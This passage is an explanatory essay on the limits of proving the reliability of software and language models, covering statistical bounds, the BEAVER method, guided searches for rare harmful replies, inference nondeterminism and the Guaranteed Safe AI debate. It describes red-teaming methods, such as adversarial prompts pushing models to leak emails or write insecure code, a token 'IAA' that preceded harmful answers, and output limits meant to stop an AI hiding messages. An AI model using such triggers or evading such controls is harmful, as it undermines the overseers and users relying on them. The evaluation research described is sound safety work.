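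In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that statistical methods can't establish such rates for software. They also considered reducing the amount of testing by using reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. They concluded that these models still need too much testing.

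The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, in the hope that the versions won't fail at the same time. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs. About 300,000 runs of each without a failure would support that rate. If the versions fail independently, they fail together once in 10^10 runs. Showing this directly would take about 30 billion runs, and without them the figure depends on the assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can't justify that assumption at such low failure rates. Heuristic estimates also multiply probabilities, so they have the same weakness.

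Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also wrote about this limit in 1993. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites them alongside the safety standard IEC 61508, which states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with probabilistic testing. The same standard highly recommends such testing for software at its most demanding safety level.

A run of successful tests is, on its own, weak evidence that an equally long run will follow. Suppose someone starts out thinking that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After n successes in a row, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1) that the next n tests will all succeed too, which is about one half for any large n. A thousand flights without a failure would thus justify roughly even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failures. Someone with good reasons to expect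 a reliable system can start from a more favourable assumption, but then most of their confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the tests. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

Language models are easier to test than aircraft. If a reply takes a second, a thousand copies of a model could produce three billion replies in about five weeks. A person or program then has to judge every reply. An automatic checker that raises a false alarm once in a million replies would give people 3,000 false alarms to review. If the checker misses a whole category of failures, the bound doesn't cover that category.

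### Counting the networks that training could produce

The rule of three requires fresh tests, so it doesn't apply to the training examples. Good results on those are expected, because training adjusts the weights until the network does well on them. Developers would still like to use the training examples as evidence, since there are often millions of them.

One solution uses finiteness, though it is the number of possible networks that matters here and not the number of inputs. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, there are only N different settings of the weights. The bound then follows in three steps:

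1. Take one network chosen before anyone has seen the examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its error rate on n random examples is more than t below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nt²).
2. The chance that this happens for at least one of the N networks is at most N times as large.
3. Setting N × e^(−2nt²) equal to 5% and solving for t gives t = √((ln N + 3)/(2n)).

With 95% confidence, no network's true error rate is more than t above its error rate on the examples. This includes the network that training produces.

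| System | Possible networks or tables | Examples | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate with three switches | 2^8 | 1,000 | 0.065 |
| Small image classifier, 100,000 weights of 32 bits | 2^3,200,000 | 60,000 | 4.3 |
| Network with a billion weights of 16 bits | 2^16,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 74 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bounds of 4.3 and 74 are vacuous. Reducing t to 0.1 for the billion-weight network would take about 550 billion independent examples. Large networks often do well on new inputs after training on far fewer, but the bound must hold for every setting of the weights, including those that memorise the examples and get everything else wrong.

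Compression can make the bound useful. Step 2 divides the 5% risk equally among all N networks, but we can instead give a network whose description takes L bits a share of 2^(−L). With a suitable code, these shares add up to at most 1. The formula becomes t = √((L × ln 2 + 3)/(2n)), which depends on the length of the description rather than the number of weights. With a million examples, t is 0.1 if the description takes about 29,000 bits, or 3.6 kilobytes, whereas the billion weights take up two gigabytes.

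Developers can't compress an ordinary network that far, but they can fix most of the weights in advance and train only a small adjustment, which has a short description. Zekri and colleagues report that Lotfi and colleagues obtained tight bounds for language models by combining compression with related statistical bounds. In one version, n is the number of documents, and in another it is the number of tokens, which is much larger.

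These bounds apply to the compressed model's average performance on text from the same source as the training text. A model can predict the next word of an encyclopedia very well on average and still give a disastrous reply to one request in a million, because such a rare failure hardly changes the average.

### A model that can write anything

A language model's failure rate can be very low, but for most models it can't be zero. Zekri and colleagues show this by treating the model as a Markov chain, which moves from one text to the next with probabilities that depend only on the current text. Each step adds a token and, once the context window is full, drops the oldest one.

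The paper's toy model has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. It can get from 000 to 101 by adding 1, then 0, then 1, passing through 001 and 010. In the same way, any model with a window of K tokens can get from any full-length text to any other in K steps, provided that every token has a positive probability at every step. That condition holds because the model's last operation is a softmax, and e^score is positive even if the score is extremely low.

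Although the list of possible texts is finite, the model has some chance of producing any text that fits in the window, including the worst one, whatever the prompt. That chance may be very small, so the only useful guarantees are limits on how large it can be.

Software around the model can rule out some texts by discarding all but the most likely tokens, or by always taking the single most likely one. Rounding can also turn a tiny probability into zero. But these exclusions come from the sampling settings or the arithmetic.

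Zekri and colleagues also prove that as the model writes more, the probability of each text approaches a value that doesn't depend on the prompt. After n steps, the probability differs from that value by at most about (1 − 2ε)^(n/K − 1), where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full-length text to another in K steps. The number of steps needed depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. Their toy model needed 300 steps at the usual temperature, but a million weren't enough at a much lower one.

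For a real model, the bound is too weak to be useful at any practical output length. GPT-3's context window can hold about 10^9,628 different full-length texts. The probabilities of reaching each of them in K steps add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 10^−9,628. The bound would stay close to 1 until the model had written more than 10^9,000 tokens.

### Adding up the likeliest replies

For a single prompt, we can do better than sampling replies and counting failures, because the model computes the exact probability of each next token. The possible replies form a tree that branches at every token. The tree is too large to explore in full unless the replies are very short, but a few branches often hold most of the probability.

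*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, for example those that together have 90% of the probability, up to a maximum of three. It then applies a standard model checker to the smaller tree of possible replies. The result is exact for the replies in that tree but doesn't cover the rest, which can have most of the probability. If each step keeps 90%, ten steps keep only 35%.

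Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, a paper they revised in 2026, keep track of the probability they haven't explored. Their method starts with a prompt and a checker, a program that labels each finished reply acceptable or unacceptable. It then repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished reply by every possible next token. At any point, the probability of an acceptable reply lies between two bounds:

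- The lower bound is the total probability of the finished replies that the checker has accepted.
- The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the finished replies that it has rejected.

The gap between the two bounds is the total probability of the replies that are still unresolved. Suppose a model controls the gate and has three tokens: "wait", "open" and an end marker. While the hold switch is on, any reply containing "open" is unacceptable. The first run of the model gives "wait" a probability of 0.6, "open" 0.3 and the end marker 0.1. The next two runs extend the two unfinished replies, starting with the more likely one.

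| Run | Reply so far | End | "wait" | "open" | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | wait | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 3 | open | 0.27 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

In run 2, for example, the model ends its reply after "wait" with probability 0.8, so the whole reply has probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. After three runs, we know that the model gives an acceptable reply with probability between 0.58 and 0.73, even though there are infinitely many possible replies. Nothing the model adds later can remove the word "open", so a checker can reject a reply as soon as that word appears. This makes run 3 unnecessary and gives bounds of 0.58 and 0.64 after two runs.

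The method stops when every unresolved reply has a probability below some tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one reply per run can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs. A longer reply is never more probable than its beginning, so every such method has to extend all the beginnings above the tolerance, and theirs extends no others. Fewer than 1,000 replies of any given length can have a probability above 0.001, so at that tolerance the method needs at most 32,000 runs for replies of up to 32 tokens, however large the vocabulary is.

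The gap can still be large when the tolerance is reached. For example, if a thousand unresolved replies each have a probability of 0.0005, the gap is 0.5.

### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. In the privacy task, the model must not output any of 3,294 email addresses from the archive of the company Enron. In the second task, it must not complete a program with insecure code, and in the third, it must not continue a sentence in a toxic way. Each task had 300 prompts, all with instructions that push the model towards misbehaving. A prompt counts as risky if the probability of an unacceptable reply is more than 10%, and as safe otherwise. If the bounds don't show which it is, the prompt is left undecided.

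| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On the privacy task, each model was risky on about half of the prompts, and few prompts were left undecided because email addresses are short. In the other two tasks, a prompt took about two minutes to check.

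The headline result is for toxicity, where the method proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method based on sampling. The ratio was 1.2 for insecure code. For privacy, the two methods proved practically the same number of prompts risky, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs.

The sampling method in this comparison is also a weak baseline. It draws replies at random but adds up only the exact probabilities of the different replies it has seen, which takes very long if a model can be toxic in thousands of ways. Ordinary statistical confidence requires far fewer replies. Gemma-3-12B's replies were toxic at least 68% of the time on average. Four toxic replies out of ten would already be strong evidence of a rate above 10%, since a model with a 10% rate would produce four or more only about 1% of the time. If 29 replies in a row are acceptable, that shows with 95% confidence that the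 prompt's rate is below 10%. BEAVER adds a bound that can't be false because of an unlucky sample.

Even this certainty depends on the computed probabilities being right. The proofs assume that the probabilities are fixed, but the software returned slightly different ones each time Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the same test on one model. As a result, three to six of the 300 prompts in a task changed category.

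### From one prompt to many

Each of these bounds holds for one prompt. To generalize to many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treated their 300 prompts as a random sample from a larger collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy collection are risky for every model. For insecure code, the figure is at least 27%.

The privacy collection has only 10,000 prompts, which combine each of 50 requests with 200 sets of instructions. At the reported speed, testing them all would take about an hour per model, and the other two collections would take five to six hours each. The researchers could therefore have tested every prompt, with no need for statistics on the prompts. But they constructed these collections themselves, and real users will send other prompts.

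Reply length is a tighter limit. The privacy replies stop after 16 tokens and the others after 32, so a reply that would turn toxic in its third sentence may count as acceptable. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that longer replies bring back the combinatorial explosion.

Lowering the tolerance narrows the gap slowly. For insecure code and the smallest model, cutting the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 took 28 times as many runs and reduced the average gap from 0.39 to 0.15. If the gap kept shrinking at this pace, reducing it to one in a billion would take, very roughly, a further 10^29 times as many runs. The method is suited to finding out whether a model fails more than 10% of the time, but much less suited to showing that it almost never fails.

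Some models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes the tree far too deep. For these models, the researchers drew 50 random chains for each prompt and computed bounds on the answer that follows each chain. Among chains that contained a draft program with no insecure code, 22% led to a risky answer for one model and 49% for another. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped before the line where the problem occurs.

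The number of prompts that stay open depends heavily on how the software picks tokens. With common settings that discard unlikely tokens, only 9 of the smallest model's 300 insecure-code prompts stayed open, compared with 144 without those settings. When the software always took the most likely token, the model had exactly one reply to each prompt, and no prompts stayed open. These bounds no longer hold if someone changes the settings, which anyone can do with an openly available model. Outsiders can't use the method on a model whose owner doesn't reveal the token probabilities.

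### What the checker checks

A bound is only as reliable as the program that judges the replies. For toxicity, this program is itself a trained network that scores each text, and a reply fails if its score reaches 0.5. In an earlier test with one of the Llama models, 243 of 318 prompts were risky with a threshold of 0.4 and 201 with a threshold of 0.8. Each count is correct for the definition of "toxic" that its threshold sets. The bound does not account for replies that the program misjudges.

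Simple checkers have the opposite problem. Everyone can see what they do, but they may not match what people care about. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) asked a model for software to break into a neighbour's wireless network. Their checker counts a reply as harmful if it names any of three tools. One reply it counted as harmful opens by warning that such hacking is illegal and unethical, then names a tool for general network tasks.

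### Showing that a model can fail

Nazeri and colleagues look for harmful replies that are too rare to turn up in a sample. Like BEAVER, their method explores the tree of replies, but it first explores the branches that seem to lead to harm. To recognise these, they average the model's internal activity over 64 harmful replies and over 64 harmless ones, and use the difference as the harmful direction. A branch scores higher if it is more probable and if the model's activity on it points in that direction. The method adds up the probabilities of all the harmful replies it finds. This sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a sound lower bound even if the scores are a poor guide.

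In one experiment, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Random sampling produced about 73 replies, none of them harmful, which gave a statistical upper bound of 4.9% on the probability of a harmful reply. (This bound uses a two-sided version of the rule of three, which gives 3.7/n instead of 3/n.) With the same budget, the guided search gave a lower bound of 6 × 10^−7. The true probability could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of about 80,000.

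The method gives no upper bound of its own, so it can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful replies they found that the model can't be certified as safe. But any model that ends in a softmax and samples from all its tokens has some chance of producing every harmful reply, so a lower bound above zero is expected and only its size matters. Some of their bounds are as low as 10^−34. A user could ask the same question every second for the age of the universe without seeing a reply that rare.

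The replies the search finds may be more useful than the bounds. In one case, it found that the odd token "IAA" was regularly among the ten most likely tokens, though still improbable, and that the model gave harmful answers after it. Once developers know of a specific failure like this, they can train a model against it.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 prompts per task for two models, with a similar budget. On toxicity with Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER proved 47 prompts risky and the guided search proved 20. BEAVER was also ahead in the other three comparisons. However, Wadhwa and colleagues used their own version of the guided search and checked whether the failure probability was above 10%, while Nazeri and colleagues had designed the search for far rarer failures.

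### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Developers who test a model on a few thousand prompts may want to know how it will behave when millions of people use it. Jones and colleagues (2025), whose work Nazeri and colleagues discuss, estimate this by measuring how likely each prompt in a sample is to produce an unwanted reply and tracking how the highest of these probabilities rises as the sample grows. Researchers can calculate the probability of a particular reply directly, without waiting for it to occur.

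Suppose the highest probability of getting the reply from any single prompt is 10^−7 among 100 prompts, 10^−6 among 1,000 and 10^−5 among 10,000. If it keeps rising tenfold with every tenfold increase in prompts, then ten million prompts will include one that produces the reply about 1% of the time. The rule of three can't predict this, because it uses only the fact that no failure has occurred.

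The forecast depends on the trend continuing and on future prompts coming from the same source as the sample. A new trick that spreads among users could quickly make both assumptions false.

Another approach is to draw replies from an unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference (Angell et al., 2026). Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful reply half the time, and the real model gives it one time in a million. Each time the reply comes up, it counts as 10^−6/0.5 = 2 × 10^−6 of a failure. Since it comes up in half the draws, the average is 10^−6, which matches the real model's rate, and a few dozen draws are enough to get close to it.

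Nazeri and colleagues point out that such estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate. If the real model can fail in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, a sample from the unsafe version will usually miss that failure, and the estimate will be too low.

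## Inputs that were not counted and effects beyond the output

Enumeration, proofs and statistical bounds all start from inputs that somebody has listed or sampled, and none of them covers what happens after the output. They can be correct and still mislead people if something else affects the output, or if an acceptable output leads to an unacceptable event.

### One prompt, eighty replies

At temperature zero, the software around a language model always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should always give the same reply. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test of this. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an openly available model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different replies. The most common one came up 78 times. All the replies were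 identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

The cause is rounding, which makes a total depend slightly on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. When a language model produces text, that order can change with the size of the batch, the group of requests a server processes together. For a given batch, the server always adds in the same order. The researchers found that the order isn't affected by the unpredictable finishing times of parallel processor cores, which many people had assumed were the cause. With a large batch, each core can work out whole sums alone, but with a small one some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum among several of them.

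The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, so their traffic changes the rounding in everyone's calculations. If two tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one scores higher. The replies then diverge because each token becomes part of the input for the next.

The server is deterministic if its input includes all the requests it is handling, but a table with one row per prompt omits the other requests. Adding a column for the batch size wouldn't help much, because the batch can change at every token. With 100 possible sizes and a reply of 1,000 tokens, a single prompt has 10^2,000 possible sequences of batch sizes. Most of them probably lead to the same few replies, but nobody can be sure of that from 1,000 runs. Giving each prompt a distribution over replies would work only while the traffic pattern stayed the same.

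The researchers removed this hidden input by rewriting the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Hardware is another hidden input. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can change a model's replies. The problem is worse for models that reason at length, because a tiny difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and a different answer.

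### Systems that remember

If a system receives one of k inputs at each step and can remember all of them, it can have k^t different histories after t steps. The gate with three switches has eight settings, so ten steps allow about a billion histories and twenty steps allow about 10^18.

The table stays manageable if the memory is small. If the gate stores only one bit, such as whether anyone has pressed an alarm since the last reset, its table needs 16 rows however long it runs. The number of rows is the number of inputs times the number of possible memory states, and one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2,466 states.

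Even a short table that someone has checked completely can leave a system's long-run behaviour open. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected a language model with 540 billion parameters to an external memory and showed that together they can carry out any computation. He did this by making them imitate a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can run any program written on its tape. His has 15 internal states, and each cell of its tape holds a 0 or a 1. The memory held the tape, the current position and a prompt for each state. Each cycle then had three steps:

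1. Software fetched the prompt for the current state and inserted the symbol at the current position.
2. The model completed the prompt. In state A with the symbol 0, for example, the right completion is to write 0, move one cell to the right and go to state B.
3. Software extracted these instructions from the model's text and updated the memory.

The model could receive only 29 different prompts in this setup. Fifteen states with two symbols each make 30 cases, but one state ignores the symbol, so its two cases share a prompt. Schuurmans tested all 29 prompts and got the right completion every time. The model's output for any single step is therefore known, but no algorithm can determine in general whether the combined system will ever stop.

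The result assumes unlimited memory, ordinary software that calls the model in a loop, and a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Schuurmans also reports that some other models failed and that he couldn't get this one to handle "if-then-else" instructions reliably. A lookup table with 30 entries could have replaced the model, so the unpredictability comes from combining a table with a memory.

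In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) replaced the external memory with the text itself. The model reads a few symbols at the start of a long text and adds its output to the end, and the reading window then moves forward by one symbol. They checked all 2,027 rules that this scheme needs on one of Google's Gemini models. The scheme still requires text of unlimited length, and it differs from the usual way of running a model whenever the text is longer than the window.

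Real memories are finite, so someone could in principle run such a system until it stops or returns to an earlier configuration. But with only 300 cells of tape, the Turing machine has 15 × 300 × 2^300 configurations, or about 10^94, which is more than the number of bits Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could process.

### A controller that loses a sensor

One option is to give a system fewer inputs and no memory. This shortens the table, but it can also merge situations that need different responses.

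Take the gate with weights 1, 1 and −2, and suppose its third input comes from a sensor that detects people in the gate's path. The gate opens in three of its eight rows, always with the path clear. Now suppose the sensor breaks and the owner removes it. Four rows are left:

| Buttons | Output | If the path is clear | If someone is in the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | Gate stays shut | Gate stays shut |
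| 0, 1 | 1 | Gate opens | Gate hits someone |
| 1, 0 | 1 | Gate opens | Gate hits someone |
| 1, 1 | 1 | Gate opens | Gate hits someone |

The outputs are now easier to list, since the gate opens whenever somebody presses a button. But the effects are harder to foresee, because they depend on whether someone is in the way, which the gate no longer detects. If people press a button 200 times a day and someone is in the way 2% of the time, the gate hits someone about four times a day. The figure might be much higher outside a school, although the table would be the same.

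Better weights wouldn't solve this. There are 16 possible tables for two buttons, and if someone can be in the way at any button setting, the only table that never hurts anyone is the one in which the gate never opens.

Removing an input does no harm if all the situations it distinguished call for the same response. The gate doesn't need an input for the colour of a visitor's coat, for example. Fewer inputs also give an attacker fewer ways to interfere. But deciding which inputs are irrelevant requires knowledge of the place where the system will work. The rule that fewer variables make a system more predictable is reasonable for outputs but can be wrong for effects.

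### Limiting the conditions of use

Another approach is to state the conditions under which a system is supposed to work. In aviation, these conditions are called the operational design domain. The term is central to machine learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024), which covers systems that take decisions automatically under human oversight. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes defining the domain through explicit parameters and categories of data, whereas developers of self-driving cars more often use scenarios.

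To take a made-up example, the domain for a network that finds the runway in camera images might be daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres, a distance of one to six kilometres and no snow. These conditions still allow far too many images to enumerate. But developers can use the domain to decide which data to collect and test, and users can use it to see where the developers make no promises.

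Conditions can move outside the specified domain during a flight, for example when fog forms on approach, so the aircraft needs a monitor that detects the change and hands control to a pilot or a simpler system. A clock is enough to check roughly for daylight, but recognising snow may take another trained network, which would have errors of its own.

Suppose an aircraft is outside the domain for one hour in 1,000, and the monitor classifies 99% of hours correctly. In 100,000 hours, it catches 99 of the 100 hours outside. It also raises 999 false alarms, about ten for every correct one, and pilots may learn to ignore it. The monitor gives no warning about a hazard that nobody thought to include in the definition of the domain.

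Defining the domain is difficult too. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on how to derive a domain for the learned part of a system from assumptions about the whole system's operation.

### Limiting the outputs

Designers can also put a small, verified component between the network and the world without changing the inputs. The gate with a weight of −1 on its hold switch opens during a hold if someone presses both buttons. A relay that cuts power to the motor whenever the hold switch is on would prevent this, whatever the network computes. Proving this doesn't require examining the network, so the same proof would work for a network with a trillion parameters and infinitely many inputs.

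For a moving vehicle, the component has to account for what could happen next. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes black-box simplex, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple backup. The advanced controller runs the system only while the backup could still bring it to safety.

Suppose a train is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a barrier, and the backup brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The train needs 20²/(2 × 1) = 200 metres to stop. If the advanced controller proposes to hold this speed for another second, the train will cover 20 metres before the backup can act, so the filter allows the proposal only if the barrier is at least 220 metres away. If the filter checks every proposal in a similar way, the train never hits the barrier, even if the advanced controller's proposals are random.

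This guarantee holds only if the measured distance is right and the brakes work as well as the filter assumes. On wet rails that allow only 0.8 metres per second squared, the train needs 250 metres to stop, and a filter that assumes 200 can let it crash. People therefore have to trust a description of the train and the track instead of the network. A filter like this is much harder to build for text, because no short formula separates harmful paragraphs from harmless ones.

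Ammann suggests a stricter limit for questions with exactly one right answer. A proof must show both that the answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This prevents it from hiding a message in its choice among several correct answers.

Limiting how much information a system outputs does not limit what that output can cause. The gate's output is a single bit, and the same bit could open a dam or cut off a hospital's power if someone connected it to those instead. A limit on each output also doesn't limit the total over time, since one bit a second adds up to about 11 kilobytes a day, enough for a short computer program. In Ammann's proposal, the answer must also pass a safety check, and that check has to cover what people or machines will do with the answer.

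### Including the world in the proof

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want proofs to cover effects directly. They point out that without a description of the world, people can only verify how inputs relate to outputs, when they often care about how inputs relate to outcomes. Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
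- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

For the train, the world model consists of the equations for motion and braking, the specification is that the train never reaches the barrier, and the verifier does the calculation that gave 220 metres.

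The world model doesn't have to be exact. It can give the brakes' deceleration as a range, such as 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second squared, and the proof then uses the worst value, 0.8. The guarantee holds as long as the true value is in that range. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation. But if the ranges are too wide, the filter will stop trains that were in no danger. A model that allows anything to happen is never wrong, but it can't support a useful guarantee.

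Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Trained simulators that nobody can inspect rank near the bottom, while causal models that experts have audited and models proved to follow from physical laws rank higher. They rank specifications similarly and acknowledge that the ambitious ones are hard. For example, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

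They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

| Chance of a model error per step | 1,000 steps | One day at one step per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 36.8% | practically 0% |
| 10^−6 | 99.9% | 91.7% |
| 10^−8 | 99.999% | 99.9% |

Suppose an engineer can estimate ε only from observations and wants 99.9% confidence for a day. By the rule of three, the model would have to match reality at every step for 3,000 days, or about eight years. A proof that covers the world therefore has the same difficulty as testing for very rare failures, unless there is some other reason to trust the model, such as well-established physics.

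### Can anyone build a good enough model?

Critics have focused on this point. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) uses NASA's Perseverance rover as an example. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal errors, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

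Dickson also argues that the most serious threats involve people, whom nobody can model precisely. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do would require simulating a human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Simulating a body would also require data on its initial state, and a project at Google that mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

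Ammann replies that safety often depends on a narrower question. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and prove that none helps the virus enter. This might also rule out some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a human body. She acknowledges that the wider defence she builds on this idea is beyond current capabilities.

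This is a good answer to the claim that every proof needs a complete simulation, but a proof still needs the right specification. Dickson mentions that someone could also cause harm by using gene-editing tools to insert a DNA sequence directly into a cell, and a proof about how viruses enter cells would not cover that.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity only if the world were fairly predictable, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be too. This argument seems weak to the extent that attack and defence need different things. A burglar needs to find only one open window, while someone proving a house secure has to check them all. An AI system can also correct its mistakes as it carries out a plan, and its world model may be one that no human can audit.

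They also reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model these are at least explicit. That is true, and it helps people find the mistakes. Ammann adds that a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to the backup when they differ. This works only if the difference shows up while there is still time to act.

The two sides disagree less about chatbots. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for them, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She expects it to work best where the science is solid and small differences don't grow chaotically, as in managing power grids and supply chains.

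### Work in 2025 and 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the largest test of these ideas. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes a £59 million programme in which nine teams were to seek quantitative guarantees for particular uses. One project is on software that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on the power grid. Operators have not adopted such software because it lacks safety guarantees.

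*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions but says they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models that people can analyse formally and whose error is measurable. It is a position paper, but it cites earlier work that achieved parts of the plan.

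*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works on models that AI systems use for planning, and concludes that a model's safety can't be inferred from its predictive accuracy. One reason is that a planner searches for the plan with the best predicted result. If a model of the train is right everywhere except on one bend, where it overestimates the grip, a planner designed to minimize travel time may choose to go fast on exactly that bend.

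ARIA (2025) said in November that it had abandoned the selection process for one part of the programme and was extending its tools from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists cybersecurity as the main application and attributes the change of direction to rapid progress in AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still leaves open how to model and specify more kinds of system.

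Even Dickson accepts that formal verification works for software, and AI is making it faster. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, researchers used AI agents to prove, in four weeks, several security properties of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. They found no new flaws, and the method correctly identified known flaws in older versions. The proofs cover parts of the protocol, not the whole app. A commenter on Ammann's post welcomed the prospect of better software security but called it "not really an AI safety agenda". Better security could still make some harmful effects less likely, since an AI system that tries to break into another computer has fewer ways to succeed if that computer's software has fewer flaws.
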